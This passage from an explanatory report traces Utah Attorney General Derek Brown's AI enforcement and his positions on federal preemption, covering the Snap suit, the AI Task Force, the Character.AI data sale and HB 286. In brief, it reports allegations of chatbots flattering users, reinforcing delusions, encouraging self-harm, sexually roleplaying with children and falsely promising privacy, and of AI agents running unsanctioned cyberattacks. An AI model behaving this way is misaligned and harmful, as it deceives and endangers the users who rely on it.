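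On March 24, 2026, Parrish dismissed Snap's entire suit. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reports that she declined to exercise jurisdiction because a federal case might unduly interfere with the state's enforcement action. Federal courts usually stay out of such cases unless the state is acting in bad faith or the circumstances are extraordinary, and she found neither, according to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026). Snap had sued first, but Utah argued that nothing substantial had happened in federal court before the state filed.

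The dismissal was a win for Brown, but it settled only which court would hear the dispute. Snap can still raise the First Amendment and Section 230 in state court, and no judge has decided whether My AI broke Utah law. In August 2026 the timeline on Brown's website listed no ruling in the state case, but it mostly records the filing of lawsuits, so it might not include a procedural ruling.

### The AI Task Force

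On November 13, 2025 Brown and North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, announced a bipartisan AI Task Force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The Attorney General Alliance, an association of attorneys general, helps to run it. The Utah Attorney General listed three aims:

- Identify emerging AI issues with law enforcement, experts and others, so that attorneys general are ready to protect the public.
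- Develop basic safeguards for AI developers to follow, especially to protect children.
- Provide a standing forum in which attorneys general can follow developments in AI and coordinate their responses.

The task force has no enforcement power. Its safeguards are not binding unless a legislature or regulator adopts them or a settlement includes them. The announcement set no deadline for writing them. Each attorney general can still sue under their own state's law.

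"Freedom means being free from manipulation or exploitation by powerful technologies," Brown said at the launch. He added that the attorneys general would protect society from abuses of AI "before they ever happen". Snap, by contrast, defends in court the freedom of companies and users to communicate without government restrictions. Brown's view of freedom gives a conservative attorney general a reason to restrain technology companies even if he does not favor regulation in general.

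One objection to the task force is that attorneys general may have to sue the companies that are helping them write the safeguards. Utah had already come close to doing so in its complaint against Snap, which it filed less than five months before the task force's launch. The complaint describes OpenAI and Microsoft as undisclosed recipients of My AI users' data. Neither company is a defendant, and Snap had the duty to disclose the sharing. But if the state's allegations are right, both of the task force's founding partners received data from a chatbot that Brown considers dangerous to children.

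The argument for cooperating with developers is that they know their systems far better than any attorney general's office does, and that a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt. Kia Floyd of Microsoft described the aim as working together to "understand and mitigate unintended consequences". The announcement does not promise the companies lenient treatment.

The safeguards could also affect later lawsuits. An attorney general could use a company's failure to follow them as evidence of carelessness, while a company that followed them could claim it acted responsibly even though its product hurt someone. That possible defense is a good reason for the attorneys general, not the companies, to decide the final text.

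### Joint letters to companies

In August 2025 Utah signed a multistate letter that asked AI companies to stop their assistants from having inappropriate conversations with children. Brown and Jackson also pressed search engines, banks and payment platforms that year to make it harder to profit from nonconsensual deepfake sexual images.

Such letters are not orders, but they can help a later case. Utah's claims against Snap depend heavily on what the company knew before it launched My AI. A company warned by dozens of attorneys general would find it hard to argue that it did not know about the danger.

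### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, whose users create chatbot characters and talk to them, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and proposed to sell its assets, including users' conversations. Brown and the Division joined a multistate filing seeking child safety and privacy protections in the sale, according to the Utah Attorney General's *Newsroom*. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that the attorneys general wanted the court to address both before allowing any sale of data.

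The attorneys general filed again on November 20. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reported that the coalition had by then grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, still including Utah. The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were up for auction, and that the only bidder the company had disclosed was a business set up one day before it was selected.

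The coalition's first filing described a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay private. Jones (2026) recounts the exchange in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. HB 452 forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling Utah users' messages to anyone, so Utah might have an argument that most other states lack. But it would have to show that the law covers a therapist character on a general entertainment platform, which is doubtful.

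The auction was due on December 1. A week earlier, Jones urged the bankruptcy court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its AI models, because the company may have built them with data it had no right to collect. Leaving children's accounts out of a sale would not remove what the models had already learned from their chats. It could also miss children who had given a false age.

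### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Utah did not join the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed on October 23 with a suit that also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. As of mid-November, Brown's newsroom listed no case against OpenAI.

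The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They claim it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some want limits on self-improving AI models. OpenAI responded that it has added parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages.

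Utah could bring a similar case. The eight states are suing under general consumer protection laws, as Utah did against Snap. Several of their allegations closely resemble Utah's claims about My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology. The Division would have to bring any claims under the Consumer Sales Practices Act, as in the Snap case.

There is no direct evidence that Brown is going easy on OpenAI, though their partnership on the task force raises that suspicion. Most other states have not sued OpenAI either. Utah may be waiting for a ruling in the Snap case, which would test much of the same legal theory, or it may be investigating OpenAI without saying so, since the Division generally cannot name a company under investigation.

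## Does Brown want states or the federal government to regulate AI?

Brown has repeatedly opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws, but he has also signed joint letters that welcome federal rules as long as states keep their own powers. Nearly all the evidence of his views comes from these letters and his office's press releases. He is not known to have said in his own words which level of government should regulate AI, or whether a strong federal law should replace Utah's. As of August 2026, the Utah Attorney General's *Op-eds and articles* page listed his opinion pieces on vaping, religious freedom and national monuments, but none on AI.

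### The 10-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their tax and spending bill. It could have stopped the Division from enforcing the Policy Act and HB 452. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July. State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against it, including Brown, according to the Utah Attorney General's office.

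Brown was on the same side as nearly every Republican senator, so his opposition reveals little about whether he would defy his party on AI. The next attempt was a better test because President Trump openly backed it.

### The November 2025 letter

In November 2025, Trump asked Congress to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. On November 25, 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories sent congressional leaders a letter urging them to refuse. They sent it through the nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG (2025) lists Utah as one of four lead states, with New Hampshire, New York and North Carolina. Brown's role in leading the effort is the strongest evidence of his position, because he was opposing a president of his own party.

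The attorneys general described AI-assisted scams and chatbots that had drawn users into delusions, self-harm and violence. Morristown Minute's *36 AGs warn Congress against ban state AI protections* quotes their description of companion chatbots that engaged children in sexual roleplay or encouraged suicide. States had already passed laws on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and the disclosure of AI, which is the subject of Utah's Policy Act. The attorneys general argued that a federal ban would keep states from acting when Congress had no protections of its own in place.

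They did not object to federal regulation in principle and offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" if it was serious about AI's risks. That offer leaves open whether they would accept preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, in return for strong national rules.

Two of the letter's other leaders were more explicit about their own views. New York's Letitia James told reporters that every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations. In a release from North Carolina's justice department, Jeff Jackson objected to Congress failing to create safeguards and then blocking the states. Brown has no known statement of his own about the letter. When he and Jackson launched the AI Task Force 12 days before the letter, Jackson complained that Congress had not acted, but Brown's statement did not mention Congress.

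Congress left the ban out of the defense bill. Twelve Republican Utah legislators had also signed a letter opposing the ban (KPCW, 2025).

### What Trump's executive order does

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) describes its main instructions:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
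- The Commerce Department must make states ineligible for certain broadband grants if their AI laws conflict with federal policy.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
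- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order.

The order does not repeal or suspend any state law, so state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted. Gibson Dunn expected lawsuits against the most significant state AI laws to fail, partly because the order identifies no federal law that preempts them.

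The order directs the White House advisers to exempt child safety laws from their draft bill, but it does not stop the task force from suing over such laws. Utah's two AI laws do not fit the exception well anyway, because they protect both adults and children.

However, neither law looks like a main target. Identifying a chatbot as AI is truthful, so Utah's disclosure rules do not require it to alter a truthful output. HB 452's other duties mostly concern users' data and advertising. Still, the task force may challenge any AI law that the US attorney general considers unlawful. If it sued Utah, Brown's office would normally defend the state.

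Utah's leaders disagreed about how much the order mattered. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, thought that Trump was targeting states such as California and Colorado, which regulate AI models themselves. Cabrera (2025), in *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations*, reports that Cullimore expected Utah to remain free to regulate how AI interacts with consumers. He still thought it "not proper" for a president to legislate by executive order. Representative Doug Fiefia called the order "overreaching" and argued that it disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states or the people any powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, had asked for a different order that would let states help protect children.

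Brown is not known to have responded publicly to the order. Neither Cabrera nor KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* quotes him.

### HB 286 and the White House letter

Two months later the White House intervened directly in Utah against HB 286, Fiefia's bill on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). The January 28 version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), placed its main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

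These developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Those with a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. They would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement or a public safety agency if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk. Employees who reported dangers would have been protected from retaliation.

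The bill would have let Brown enforce the safety rules by suing on the Office's behalf for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Office could not have imposed fines itself, so penalties would have depended on his lawsuits. Under the Policy Act and HB 452, by contrast, the Division can fine a company without him. The legislature could also have given the penalty money to his office for investigations, expert witnesses and litigation. The bill did not specify whether he needed the Office's consent to sue.

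A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's legislative leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The one-line message gave no legal argument, according to Deseret News. House leaders canceled a floor vote that month, citing unresolved questions. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concern about states writing rules that touch national security.

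The bill never reached the Senate. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House filed it with its failed bills on March 6, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the Senate. The White House letter was probably a major reason the bill failed, but the bill also had local critics. Senator Daniel McCay told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Butler Eagle, that it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

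ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, urged Utah's leaders to pass the bill and called it "the bare minimum". Brown is not known to have taken a side, even though the bill would have given his office new work and possibly new money.

### One national standard or 50 sets of rules?

Trump argued for a national standard, telling reporters that companies could not invest if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" and that the race with China would have only one winner. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also called for national standards. Utah Senate President Stuart Adams shared the worry that a patchwork of state rules could threaten national security.

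The cost argument is strongest against laws on how developers build and test models. A company cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for everyone. The argument is much weaker against Utah's existing laws. Neither law requires a company to get state approval before launching a chatbot. Labeling a chatbot as AI costs little, whether in Utah alone or everywhere, and seems unlikely to help China.

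Fiefia replies that states are "closer to the ground" and can adjust quickly as AI changes. Utah's experience supports him, since the legislature narrowed the Policy Act a year after passing it. But it also supports the companies' case, because they had to learn a new set of definitions and duties within that year.

The states also point out that Congress has offered nothing to replace their laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the proposed 10-year moratorium an "AI amnesty" for that reason. A strong federal law would resolve this objection but not the argument about speed. Both arguments appear in the November 2025 letter, so it leaves unclear whether Brown would give up Utah's rules for good federal ones.

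### The letters on children's online safety

Two letters from 2026 give a better idea of the federal law Brown could support. On February 10, Utah joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in urging Congress to advance the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and reject the House version. The coalition's concerns included preemption and the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (NAAG, 2026).

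On May 26, Utah and 43 other jurisdictions opposed another House bill, the KIDS Act, because it would broadly preempt state laws on children's online safety. According to NAAG, they preferred federal measures that "complement state authority" and praised the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act for preserving state enforcement.

Utah led neither letter, both concern online platforms in general more than AI, and Brown may not agree with every sentence he signed. Still, both are consistent with the letter he helped lead in November 2025. In all three, the attorneys general accepted a federal role but resisted bills that would take power from the states.

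### Two requests to Congress in September 2026

By September 2026 the debate had widened to the dangers of the most advanced models, after AI agents carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a machine learning platform. On September 14, Cox asked Congress for a national framework on frontier AI. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reports that he wanted mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the models. He also wanted to stop sales of necessary components to China. HB 286 had included versions of the first three.

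Cox still supported state regulation. In February he had acknowledged the logic of Trump's plan for American dominance in AI but defended state safety laws, according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). He seems to want Congress to set rules for developing frontier models and states to protect children and families. Trump rejected the call for new federal rules, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

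Ten days after Cox's letter, another group of attorneys general asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols". They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (Lund, 2026) gives the number of states as 23 but lists 24, along with the District of Columbia and American Samoa, and Utah is not on the list.

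James and Jackson signed, but Brown and New Hampshire's attorney general, the other two leaders of the November 2025 letter, did not. Brown has not publicly explained why. He may have disagreed with the request, preferred different wording or had an unrelated reason, so his missing signature is not evidence that he opposes federal regulation. Cox's letter does not show Brown's position either, because voters elect the attorney general separately and he does not answer to the governor.

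### Where federal preemption stands

Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws as of November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a draft policy statement saying that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Policy statements do not have the force of law, as Gibson Dunn had pointed out. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled.

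In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. That month, Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers who wrote to oppose a three-year freeze.

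Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general consumer law, rules for businesses that deploy AI and protections for minors. On November 19, Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law did. The likely effects on Utah would be:

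| Utah law or bill | FRONTIER Act as introduced | With Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Act and HB 452 | Probably survive as rules for businesses that deploy AI | Probably survive |
| Consumer Sales Practices Act | Survives as general law | Survives |
| HB 286's catastrophic risk plans and reports, if revived | Mostly blocked | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| HB 286's child protection plans, if revived | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

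The first row is less certain for a company like OpenAI, which develops a model and offers it to the public. A court would have to decide whether a Utah rule applied to it as a developer or as a business deploying AI.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a bill that protects stronger state laws. Fiefia, who beat McCay in a June primary, will then be in the Utah Senate and could reintroduce HB 286. Brown has no known position on the FRONTIER Act.
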